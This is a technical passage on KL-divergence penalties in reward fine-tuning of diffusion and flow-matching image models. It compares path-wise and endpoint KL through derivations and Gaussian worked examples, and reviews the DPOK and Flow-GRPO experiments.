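Each term follows from the chain rule. During a short interval $\Delta$, the fine-tuned sampler jumps to $y$ with probability $R_p\Delta$, and the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for that jump is $\log(R_p/R_q)$. This gives the first term. Most of the time no jump occurs, which also contributes to the divergence. The probability of staying put is $1-\Delta\sum_y R_p$ under the fine-tuned model and $1-\Delta\sum_y R_q$ under the other. For small $\Delta$, the log of their ratio is $\Delta\sum_y(R_q-R_p)$, which gives the other two terms.

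If the fine-tuned model makes a jump at rate 2 and the reference makes it at rate 1, the jump adds $2\log 2-1 \approx 0.39$ nats to the KL divergence per unit of time. If the fine-tuned model never makes a jump that the reference makes at rate 1, this adds 1 nat per unit of time, so the fine-tuned model can drop a jump and keep the divergence finite. If it makes a jump that the reference never makes, the divergence is infinite.

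If we write $\rho = R_q/R_p$, the expression in the sum becomes $R_p(\rho-1-\log\rho)$. In discrete diffusion, a "score" is a ratio between the probabilities of two noised states. Each jump rate is this ratio multiplied by a noising rate that both models share, so $\rho$ is also the ratio of the two models' scores. *Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion* (2026) measures the error of a learned score with the same expression $\rho-1-\log\rho$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, this expression is approximately $(\rho-1)^2/2$, so it resembles the Gaussian formula but uses the squared relative difference between scores instead of the squared difference of gradients.

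For masked diffusion the formula simplifies further. Let each masked position be filled at a rate $c(u)$ fixed by the schedule, with the token drawn from the network's predicted distribution $\pi^i(\cdot\mid x)$ for position $i$. The total rate at each position is then $c(u)$ under both models, the terms $-R_p+R_q$ cancel in the sum, and the integrand becomes

$$c(u)\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_p^i(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_q^i(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

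Every position is filled exactly once, at rate $c(u)$, so the integral equals the sum of the token-level divergences at the moments when the positions are filled, averaged over sampled texts. If the fine-tuned model assigns two words probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference assigns them 0.5 each, that position contributes about 0.37 nats. If a sampler fills several positions at once, independently of each other, the divergence for that step is the sum of the token-level divergences at those positions.

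This simplification requires that the filling order does not depend on the network. Some samplers first fill the positions where the network is most confident, so the two models can fill positions in different orders. If the choice of position is deterministic, the reference may assign zero probability to the fine-tuned model's order, which makes the path-wise KL infinite, as it is for a deterministic image sampler.

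## How the path-wise KL relates to the divergence between finished samples

Users see only the finished image, so developers would most like to control the endpoint KL. Khalafi and colleagues make this point about their own methods, and they use the endpoint KL when combining pretrained models. For reward fine-tuning, they use the path-wise KL instead, because their way of computing the endpoint KL does not work on a model that is still in training. This substitution is reasonable because the path-wise KL is never smaller than the endpoint KL. But it can be much larger, by an amount that depends on the sampler as well as the two networks.

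### Splitting the divergence at the finished sample

The score-difference formula came from factoring the probability of a trajectory step by step from the noisy end. One can also factor it from the clean end:

$$p(x_{0:T}) = p_0(x_0)\,p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0), \qquad q(x_{0:T}) = q_0(x_0)\,q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0).$$

Here $p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ is the distribution of histories, meaning the noisy states through which the fine-tuned model could have arrived at the finished sample $x_0$. The log ratio of the two trajectory probabilities is a sum of two log ratios, one for the finished sample and one for its history. Averaging over trajectories from $p$ gives

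$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0) + \mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_0}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so the path-wise KL is at least as large as the endpoint KL. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning robot controllers within a divergence budget, proves the same bound for continuous paths with the data-processing inequality. This inequality states that applying the same function to samples from two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. In the proof, the function keeps only the last state of the path.

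The inequality also applies to anything computed from the finished sample. Many image models denoise a compressed representation and then decode it into pixels. The path-wise KL is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' distributions of decoded images, and also on the divergence between their distributions of reward scores.

Because the path-wise KL is never smaller than the endpoint KL, a developer who fine-tunes a model to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the path-wise KL is maximising a lower bound on the endpoint objective $J(p)$. A small path-wise KL also limits how much the output can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given kind of image differs between the two models by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the endpoint KL or anything larger. At a path-wise KL of 0.02 nats, no kind of image can become more or less frequent by more than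 10 percentage points. The guarantee weakens quickly, and at 2 nats it rules nothing out, since $\sqrt{2/2}=1$.

A large path-wise KL does not imply a large endpoint KL, because any amount of it can come from differences in how the two models reach the same sample. Suppose the reference reaches every image by one of two routes, each half the time, while the fine-tuned model produces the same distribution of images but always takes the first route. The endpoint KL is zero and the path-wise KL is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If half of the reference's images were dogs, a model that stopped producing dogs but was otherwise unchanged would have an endpoint KL of the same size. Passaro and colleagues object that the usual penalty penalizes the model for changing its sampling dynamics even if the distribution of its outputs stays the same.

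The second term can grow far beyond 0.69 nats without any change in the output. Take data that follows a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and the noising process

$$dX = -X\,du + \sqrt2\,dW,$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at the clean sample to some horizon $U$. This process leaves a standard Gaussian as it is, so the exact score is $-x$ at every noise level. In the stochastic sampler with $\eta=1$, the drift is then $x+2s(x,u)=-x$. Now let the fine-tuned network output $-x+\tfrac12 Jx$, where $Jx$ is the point $x$ turned by 90 degrees around the origin. Its sampler has the drift $-x+Jx$, which makes every path circle the origin on its way. A standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so the distribution of states is unchanged at every noise level and the endpoint KL is zero. The squared score difference averages $\tfrac14\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2=\tfrac12$, and with $g^2=2$ the path-wise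 KL grows by half a nat per unit of noising time. Over a horizon of 10 it reaches 5 nats. A model would have the same endpoint KL of 5 nats if it produced only one in 148 of the reference's images and dropped the rest.

### When the two divergences are equal

The second term has an exact expression, which one can find by following the sampler's paths backwards, from the finished image to the noise. A diffusion process run backwards in time is again a diffusion with the same amount of noise. Its drift is the negative of the original drift plus the noise variance times $\nabla\log p_u$, the gradient of the log density of the states that the process actually visits. At $\eta=1$, the fine-tuned sampler has the drift $\tfrac12g^2x+g^2s_p$, so its backward drift is

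$$-\tfrac12 g^2x - g^2 s_p(x,u) + g^2\,\nabla\log p_u(x).$$

If the network's output equals the true score of the visited states, the last two terms cancel, leaving $-\tfrac12g^2x$. This is the drift of the noising process, which doesn't depend on the model. Two such models therefore have the same distribution over histories for any given finished sample, so the second term is zero and the path-wise KL equals the endpoint KL.

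If the cancellation is incomplete, Girsanov's theorem gives the size of the remainder. Comparing the backward drifts of the two models yields, for $\eta=1$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0)=\frac12\int g^2\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\Big\|\big(s_p-s_q\big)-\big(\nabla\log p_u-\nabla\log q_u\big)\Big\|^2du.$$

The first bracket is the difference between the two networks' outputs. The second is the difference between the true scores of the distributions their samplers produce. In the rotation example, both samplers produce the same Gaussian at every level, so the second bracket is zero and all of the path-wise KL is excess.

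When both networks are exact, these facts turn the score-difference integral into a formula for the endpoint KL. Let $p_u$ and $q_u$ be the distributions of noised data starting from two data distributions $p_0$ and $q_0$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_U\,\|\,q_U)+\frac12\int_0^U g^2\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\big\|\nabla\log p_u-\nabla\log q_u\big\|^2du.$$

The first term on the right disappears when the horizon is long enough for the noise to erase the data. The identity describes how adding the same noise to two distributions makes them indistinguishable, and the squared score difference measures how quickly this happens.

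Yang Song, Durkan, Murray and Ermon published this identity in 2021 in their work on maximum-likelihood training of score-based models (Yang Song is not the Song of the deterministic sampler). Zhao and colleagues cite that work for a related result, that weighting the score-matching loss by $g^2$ turns it into a bound on the model's log-likelihood. Lemma 2 of Khalafi and colleagues is a version for samplers with a finite number of steps:

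$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\tilde\omega_t\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_t}\big\|s_p(x,t)-s_q(x,t)\big\|^2+\epsilon_T.$$

The lemma assumes that $s_p$ and $s_q$ are the scores of two noising processes with the same schedule. The error $\epsilon_T$ comes from using finitely many steps and shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ if the log ratio of the two output densities and the difference between the two scores are bounded.

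Lemma 2 describes $\tilde\omega_t$ only as a time-dependent constant. The continuous identity gives its value as $g^2/2$ per unit of time, or about $(1-r_t)/2$ per step. The formula in the proof is wrong because Lemma 4 uses the signal-to-noise ratio where the derivation needs the noise-to-signal ratio. Taken literally, it implies that the two distributions become more alike as the noise is removed. Even with the ratio inverted, the formula lacks a factor of $\alpha_t$, which arises because rescaling the data changes its score. These errors don't affect Lemma 2, which states only that a suitable weight exists.

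The sum in Lemma 2 has the same form as the path-wise KL, and for $\eta=1$ and fine steps the weights also agree. Adding up weighted squared score differences would therefore give the endpoint KL for one pair of models and an overestimate for another, and we couldn't tell which from the number alone.

### Why a network in training falls outside the identity

A neural network can output any vector at any noisy image, but a score must meet two requirements. At each noise level, it must be the gradient of some function, which rules out the circling term $Jx$ from the earlier example. The scores at different noise levels must also be consistent with each other, because they all come from blurring the same distribution of clean images. The score at a low noise level therefore determines the scores at all higher levels. A network that changes its output at only one noise level violates this second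 requirement.

Pretraining pushes a network towards both properties because the true score minimises the pretraining loss. Reward fine-tuning does not, because each update changes the weights so that one particular sampler's trajectories end in images with higher rewards, and no part of the update keeps the network's outputs consistent across noise levels. Khalafi and colleagues do not use Lemma 2 in alignment for this reason, since they see no guarantee that the network being trained is the score of any noising process.

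Composition is different because they can aim at a known score. The target is a weighted product of the pretrained models' distributions. They approximate its score at each noise level by a weighted sum of the pretrained scores, use this sum to draw samples from the product, and then train a network on those samples with the ordinary denoising loss. The trained network is approximately a true score, so Lemma 2 applies approximately. For a reward-weighted distribution, they don't have these intermediate scores.

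They also list two errors that remain in the composition case. The trained network only approximates the true score, and they average over states generated with this network instead of the exact process. Adding Gaussian noise to finished images sampled from the true product would reduce the second error, because the noised images have the right distribution. This sampling required too much computation in their image experiments, so they used a surrogate score both to generate images and to compute the divergence. Their endpoint KL values for image models are therefore estimates, and nobody has measured their error.

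### How sampler noise changes the path-wise KL

The equality at $\eta=1$ is lost as soon as the sampler adds a different amount of fresh noise, even if both networks are exact. In the continuous-time formula derived earlier, $\eta$ enters through the factor in front of the integral and through the distribution of the visited states. With exact scores and a long horizon, that distribution does not depend on $\eta$, so everything except the factor has the same value for every sampler. At $\eta=1$ this value is the endpoint KL. Hence

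$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\left(\frac{1+\eta^2}{2\eta}\right)^2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0),$$

and subtracting the endpoint KL leaves $\left(\frac{1-\eta^2}{2\eta}\right)^2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0)$ for the divergence between histories.

Lowering the noise also makes the sampler multiply the score by a smaller factor, which brings the two models' predicted next states closer together. But the noise shrinks by more than the difference between those states, so the path-wise KL increases. At $\eta=0.5$, the difference is 62.5% of its value at $\eta=1$, while the noise is 50% of its value. Measured in units of noise, the difference is therefore 1.25 times as large, and its square is about 1.56 times as large. Adding more noise than the exact time reversal also increases the path-wise KL, and $\eta=2$ gives the same factor as $\eta=0.5$.

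At $\eta=0$ the factor is infinite, because the two models carry the same starting noise along different paths. A path from the fine-tuned model has probability zero under the reference, no matter how similar the two distributions of finished images are.

For exact scores, the equality between this expression and the endpoint KL in Zhao and colleagues' theorem can therefore hold only at $\eta=1$. They also prove a separate bound for deterministic samplers, assuming that the pretrained network is exact. Under that assumption, the endpoint KL is at most an unknown constant times an integral of the score difference in the $H^1$ norm, which measures both the size of the difference and how rapidly it changes from point to point. The rate of change matters because a deterministic sampler can raise the density of an image by squeezing nearby paths together, and the squeezing depends on how the score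 varies. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues replace the $H^1$ norm with the ordinary squared difference and tune the unknown constant together with the penalty weight. After that replacement, the penalty no longer has a proven relation to the endpoint KL.

### A worked Gaussian example

The figures in this example are calculated here, not taken from a paper. The example again uses the noising process $dX=-X\,du+\sqrt2\,dW$, now in one dimension and with a very long horizon. The reference generates $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the fine-tuned model generates $\mathcal N(2,1)$. The equal-variance formula gives an endpoint KL of $2^2/2=2$ nats.

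After noising for a time $u$, the reference distribution is still $\mathcal N(0,1)$, while the other has become $\mathcal N(2e^{-u},1)$. The exact scores are $-x$ and $-(x-2e^{-u})$, so they differ by $2e^{-u}$ at every $x$. Since $g^2=2$, the path-wise KL at $\eta=1$ is

$$\frac12\int_0^\infty 2\cdot 4e^{-2u}\,du = 2.$$

At $\eta=0.5$ the factor of 1.5625 raises the path-wise KL to 3.125 nats. At $\eta=0.1$ the factor is about 25.5 and the path-wise KL is about 51 nats. The finished samples follow $\mathcal N(2,1)$ in all of these cases, so their divergence stays at 2 nats, which is only about 4% of the penalty at $\eta=0.1$.

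These numbers affect the choice of the penalty weight $\beta$, because a value that works with one sampler can almost prevent learning with another. As long as the network remains an exact score, a path-wise penalty of weight $\beta$ acts like an endpoint penalty whose weight is $\beta$ times the factor. In the earlier example of two images with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal share of the better image at $\beta=0.25$ was 98%. Under a path-wise penalty with the same $\beta$, it would still be 98% at $\eta=1$, but 93% at $\eta=0.5$ and 54% at $\eta=0.1$.

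The endpoint and path-wise KLs can differ even at $\eta=1$ if the noising horizon is too short. If noising stops at $U=1$, the data has not quite disappeared, but both samplers still start from $\mathcal N(0,1)$. With the same two score functions and $\eta=1$, the fine-tuned sampler then produces a mean of about 1.73 instead of 2. Its endpoint KL is 1.50 nats and its path-wise KL is 1.73 nats. They differ because the finished sample still depends on its starting noise. This dependence also biases what a penalised model learns, and memoryless schedules remove it.

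### The cheapest path is not always an exact score

So far the fine-tuned network has been an exact score, but training with a penalty at $\eta=0.5$ can favor a different network. Exact scores produce $\mathcal N(2,1)$ with a path-wise KL of 3.125 nats, while the lower bound is 2 nats. In the Gaussian example, a network can reach this bound by adding $0.8\,e^{-u/4}$ to the reference score, instead of the $2e^{-u}$ that the exact solution adds. The exact solution makes most of its change near the clean end, while this network makes a smaller change there and a larger one at higher noise levels.

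With the sampler at $\eta=0.5$, both networks generate $\mathcal N(2,1)$. With any other sampler their outputs differ, because only the network with the exact score generates the same distribution for every amount of fresh noise. The mean of the other network's finished samples is 1.28 at $\eta=1$ and 3.2 with the deterministic sampler. The table gives both divergences in nats, which, like the rest of the example, are calculated and not measured in an experiment.

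| Sampler noise $\eta$ | Exact score: path-wise KL | Exact score: endpoint KL | Cheapest at $\eta=0.5$: path-wise KL | Cheapest at $\eta=0.5$: endpoint KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.125 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 2 | 32.6 | 4.8 |
| 0 | infinite | 2 | infinite | 5.12 |

Within each row, the endpoint KL never exceeds the path-wise KL, as the decomposition requires. This bound applies only to the sampler used to measure the path-wise KL, so it need not hold across rows. Suppose a developer trains the network whose path-wise KL is 2 nats at $\eta=0.5$. The endpoint KL for images from that sampler is then at most 2 nats. If the finished product uses the deterministic sampler for speed, the endpoint KL is 5.12 nats, more than twice that limit.

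This conflict does not arise at $\eta=1$ with a long horizon. The exact score reaches the lower limit of 2 nats, so it minimises the penalty, and it is safe to use with any sampler.

### How large the gap is in practice

The decomposition allows the endpoint KL to be anything from zero to the full path-wise KL, so its typical share has to be measured by experiment. Dong and colleagues measured both quantities on a small problem whose target was a mixture of Gaussians. They tested eight path-wise KL budgets, from 0.5 to 4 nats, in each of 2, 8 and 16 dimensions, for a total of 24 settings. They computed the path-wise KL by summing per-step divergences along sampled trajectories. For the endpoint KL, they computed output densities with the change-of-variables formula, which tracks volume along the trajectory, and averaged over 3,000 samples.

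The endpoint KL was at least 44% of the path-wise KL in every setting. The share was lowest in 8 dimensions at the smallest budget, where the endpoint KL was 0.35 nats and the path-wise KL was 0.80. It was almost as low in 16 dimensions at a budget of 1.5 (0.70 and 1.59 nats). It was highest in 8 dimensions at a budget of 2 (1.73 and 1.74 nats). The share did not rise or fall steadily with the budget. Averaged over the eight budgets, it was 78% in 2 dimensions, 76% in 8 and 61% in 16.

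Dong and colleagues conclude that the bound remains informative in practice. Their sampler used the amount of noise that corresponds to $\eta=1$, so two exact scores would have given a share of 100% throughout. The shortfall must therefore come from networks that are not exact scores, from coarse sampling steps, or from errors in the two estimates. A sampler with less noise would have given a share below 100% even with exact scores.

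The comparison is complicated because the endpoint KL was computed by change of variables, which gives the density of samples from a deterministic sampler, whereas the path-wise KL belongs to a stochastic one. The two samplers have the same output distribution when the scores are exact, but may not for trained networks, as the table above illustrates. The ratio of endpoint to path-wise KL is therefore not strictly the share that appears in the decomposition. It could exceed 100%, although it did not in any of the 24 settings.

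In another experiment in the same paper, the endpoint KL fell well below 40% of the path-wise KL. The experiment used three two-dimensional shapes (a ring of eight Gaussians, a spiral and a rolled-up sheet), with 9,000 samples for each estimate. The lowest share was 23%, with an endpoint KL of 0.63 nats and a path-wise KL of 2.72. The paper also tested QAM, an earlier method that fixes the strength of the reward and sets no budget. With a weak reward on the ring, QAM had an endpoint KL of 0.02 nats and a path-wise KL of 0.17, a share of about 12%. Increasing the reward tenfold from its weakest setting raised the path-wise KL on the ring only from 0.16 to 0.25 nats. On the spiral, it stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 over the same range.

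One plausible reading is that training adds some path-wise KL regardless of the reward. Small errors in the network's output add to the squared score difference even when they have little effect on the finished samples. When the reward barely changes the model, these errors make up most of the total. If that is right, a low path-wise KL is a poor guide to the small changes in finished samples that a developer might want to detect, though it still gives an upper bound on their size.

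The question remains open for image models. The average share fell at 16 dimensions, which may be an accident of a few training runs or the start of a trend. Even a small image has thousands of dimensions, which give a network many more ways to change its trajectories without changing its images. The mixtures also had a simple known form, unlike the distribution of photographs that match a prompt.

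Repeating the measurement on images would take a lot of computation, because the exact change-of-variables formula requires one derivative computation per coordinate at every step. A single estimate of the endpoint KL for 32-by-32 colour images, which have 3,072 coordinates, would take about 920 million derivative computations with 50 steps, 3,000 samples and two models. Randomised methods can estimate the same quantity with far fewer computations, but they add noise, which matters when estimating a small difference between two large log-probabilities.

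## DPOK and Flow-GRPO: a penalty inside reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning updates an image model thousands of times, too many to compute the endpoint KL at every update. Methods based on reinforcement learning therefore penalise the path-wise KL instead. This penalty also suits reinforcement learning, which trains a system to make a sequence of decisions, because the path-wise KL is a sum over that sequence.

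### Sampling as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state, collecting rewards along the way or at the end. Its policy is the probability distribution from which it draws its action in each state. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes denoising in these terms. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next image $x_{t-1}$, which becomes the image in the new state. The policy is the Gaussian $p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ that the sampler already computes. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward function scores the finished image, so an image made in 50 steps results from 50 actions but receives one score.

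This view lets developers train on rewards that have no gradient, such as a program that counts the objects in an image. The probability of a trajectory is a product of step probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the fine-tuned network and $\phi_t = \nabla_\theta\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ the gradient for a single step. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{p}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb E_{p}\big[(\phi_1+\phi_2+\cdots+\phi_T)\,r(x_0)\big].$$

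The update uses only the reward's value, which scales the gradient of $\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$. Following this gradient moves the predicted mean towards the sampled $x_{t-1}$, and a higher reward moves it further. Over many trajectories, the steps that tend to precede high rewards become more likely.

The gradient estimate is noisy because every step in a trajectory gets the same reward, whether or not it helped. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. Fan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward from a partly denoised image and used its prediction as the baseline. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the final score from ImageReward, the model of human preferences they used as the reward, from 0.86 to 1.51.

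The chain rule splits the path-wise KL into one divergence per step, so the penalised objective is

$$\mathbb E_{p}\left[r(x_0) - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\right].$$

Each decision now has its own penalty, which we can compute as soon as the sampler reaches $x_t$, while the reward arrives only at the end. The best decision also depends on later penalties, because a step that takes the image into a region where the two networks' outputs differ increases the penalties for the following steps.

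The formulation also applies outside image generation. In *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) use it to generate crystal structures with chosen properties. They add a KL penalty to preserve what the model learned about materials in pretraining.

### DPOK: the bound and the update

DPOK stands for diffusion policy optimization with KL regularization. Fan and colleagues would have preferred to penalise the endpoint KL, which is the divergence between finished images, but it has no closed form, so they penalise the path-wise KL as an upper bound on it. They contrast this with language models, where a KL over the whole sequence of tokens is the natural choice. That KL is already an endpoint KL because the tokens are the output, whereas the user does not receive a diffusion model's intermediate states.

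Their objective also weights the reward by $\alpha$. In the single-prompt experiments, $\alpha = 10$ and the KL weight is 0.01, so dividing by $\alpha$ gives a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.001$ in the notation used here. This penalty is weak, since in the objective as written, a path-wise KL of 100 nats offsets only 0.1 points of ImageReward. The corresponding reward-weighted distribution would increase an image's relative probability by a factor of about 22,000 for 0.01 points of extra reward. A model trained for a limited time is unlikely to get close to such an extreme optimum, so the length of training probably also limited the drift.

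With $\phi_t$ again for the gradient of one step's log-probability, the update follows

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\phi_t\,r(x_0) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

The penalty part of this gradient treats the visited states as fixed. The exact gradient has another term, which accounts for how each step affects the penalties at all later steps. Fan and colleagues omit this term to save computation and report that the update works well in practice without it.

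A small example shows the effect of this omission. Suppose the first step chooses between two routes, which the reference takes equally often. Under the reference, the first route ends in an image with reward 1 in 10% of cases and reward 0 otherwise, while the second always ends in reward 0.6. At $\beta = 0.25$, the optimum of the full objective takes the first route 37% of the time, because raising that route's average reward requires a large change at the second step, which the KL term penalizes. If the first step ignores this later penalty, it takes the first route 74% of the time, and the path-wise KL is 1.29 nats instead of 0.62. The shorter update can therefore lead to more drift from the reference than the stated $\beta$ implies.

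### What DPOK's experiments found

Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one prompt at a time, generating 20,000 images in each run. The four prompts tested colour ("A green colored rabbit"), composition, counting and location. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on 20,000 images from the original model, giving more weight to images with higher rewards. The reinforcement-learning models achieved higher ImageReward scores on all four prompts, and eight human raters preferred their images for both quality and fit to the prompt.

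The supervised models also had a KL penalty, but in the forward direction, because their training images came from the reference. The derivation of this penalty applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it does not hold ($(1+1)^2$ is larger than $1^2+1^2$). A factor of 2 corrects the bound, and the penalty weight can absorb it.

Fan and colleagues trained models on the rabbit prompt with and without the penalty and scored 50 images from each. With the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved high ImageReward and aesthetic scores. Without it, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. In supervised training, the penalty also improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to the images used to evaluate the penalty, which are new samples from the current model in reinforcement learning but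 a fixed set in supervised training.

The paper gives the scores from this comparison only as a bar chart. The comparison used one prompt and 50 images per model, so it shows that a penalty can help but provides little evidence of how much it helps in general.

The printed scores come from larger runs that all used the penalty. After training on 104 prompts from the MS-COCO image collection, average ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set designed to test general abilities, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. These runs had a tenth of the KL weight of the single-prompt runs. Reward rose without a loss in aesthetic score, but we can't credit the penalty for this because there was no matching run without it.

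Another test used the prompt "Four roses", for which the reference model tended to draw whiskey because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning made the model draw flowers and raised ImageReward from −0.52 to 1.12. The penalty did not prevent this large change, as expected given its low weight.

### Making a flow sampler stochastic

Many newer image models use flow matching and sample deterministically, so their path-wise KL becomes infinite as soon as fine-tuning changes the velocity along the sampled paths. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems with applying reinforcement learning to such samplers. Reinforcement learning requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation for a deterministic sampler. It also requires trying different actions from the same state, and a deterministic sampler has only one. *Flow-GRPO* therefore replaces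 the sampler with a stochastic one that has the same distribution of states at every noise level.

The replacement adds fresh noise and a drift that cancels the noise's effect on the distribution. Let $p_t$ be the density of the states at noise level $t$. Fresh noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$ per unit of time spreads this density out, changing it at the rate $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2p_t$. The added drift, $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$, pushes states towards higher density. Any drift $m$ changes the density at the rate $-\nabla\cdot(m\,p_t)$. Since $p_t\nabla\log p_t = \nabla p_t$, the added drift contributes $-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla^2p_t$, which cancels the noise term, so the density changes as it would under the original flow.

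Writing the score in terms of the predicted velocity, and taking a step of size $h$ from $t$ to $t-h$, gives the stochastic sampler

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big(x_t+(1-t)\,v(x_t,t)\Big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt h\;z.$$

The penalty per step now follows from the equal-variance formula. The terms in $x_t$ are common to the fine-tuned model and the reference, so the distance between their predicted means is

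$$h\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)\|v_p-v_q\|.$$

The step noise has variance $\sigma_t^2h$. Squaring the distance and dividing by $2\sigma_t^2h$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_t)\big) = \frac h2\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\right)^2\|v_p-v_q\|^2.$$

The term $1/\sigma_t$ comes from the original flow and makes the penalty go to infinity as the noise goes to zero. The other term grows with the noise and comes from the corrective drift, which also depends on the velocity. The weight is smallest when $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$, the noise of the exact time reversal ($\eta=1$).

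Liu and colleagues choose $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$. Substituting this into the formula simplifies it to

$$\frac h2\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\|v_p-v_q\|^2.$$

The same velocity difference therefore adds 81 times as much to the KL at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The sampler noise level is $\eta = a/\sqrt2\approx0.49$, so for exact scores the path-wise KL would be about 1.6 times the endpoint KL. The chosen noise is infinite at $t=1$, where sampling starts, so an implementation has to cap it there.

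The value of $a$ affects learning as well as the penalty. In text-rendering tests, Liu and colleagues found that reward rose more slowly at $a=0.1$ because the sampler explored too little. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Still more noise ruined the images and caused training to fail. For the same velocity difference, the penalty at $a=0.1$ is about 32 times as large as at 0.7, so the same $\beta$ restricts the model much more.

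Liu and colleagues saw no difference between images from the original model's deterministic and stochastic samplers at 40 steps, but with 10 stochastic steps, colours drifted and fine details blurred. They still trained with 10 steps because training was more than four times as fast as with 40 and reached the same final reward. The method compares images made in the same way, so the comparison can still be informative when all of them are somewhat blurred.

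Flow-GRPO returns to 40 steps for evaluation, and the images it uses to show training progress come from the deterministic sampler. However, the penalty measures the path-wise KL of the 10-step stochastic sampler, and the Gaussian example showed that the resulting bound need not hold for images from another sampler.

### How Flow-GRPO weighs reward against drift

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first used for language models, avoids training a second network to predict rewards. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues generate 24 images, subtract the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the image's advantage $A$, which replaces the reward in the update.

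Each step's contribution to the update is the advantage times the ratio of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the slightly older model that generated the images. Flow-GRPO clips this ratio, which removes the incentive to change a step's probability much in a single update. Small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL term limits the distance from the pretrained model. The gradient of the KL term treats the sampled states as fixed, so Flow-GRPO omits the same part of the gradient as DPOK does.

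Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty's weight relative to the reward depend on the prompt. If the rewards in a group have standard deviation $\varsigma$, maximising $A$ minus $\beta$ times the KL is the same as maximising the reward minus $\beta\varsigma$ times the KL. With $\beta=0.04$, the weight in units of reward is 0.01 for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.0004 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. The penalty is weakest, relative to the reward, for prompts whose images all score about the same, where the small differences in score may be mostly error.

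### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks. The first used prompts in the style of GenEval, a composition benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the image shows three, the counting reward is 0.75. The second task was to render a given text on a sign, with a reward that falls with the number of character edits needed to correct the result. The third used PickScore as the reward. The penalty weight was 0.04 for the first two tasks and 0.01 for the third.

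To detect over-optimisation, Flow-GRPO also generated images for DrawBench prompts and scored them with models not used in training. The table gives four of these scores. DeQA measures distortions and other low-level flaws, while ImageReward and UnifiedReward predict human preferences. The original model's three task scores are for composition, text and PickScore, in that order.

| Task and run | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
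|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Composition, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Composition, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
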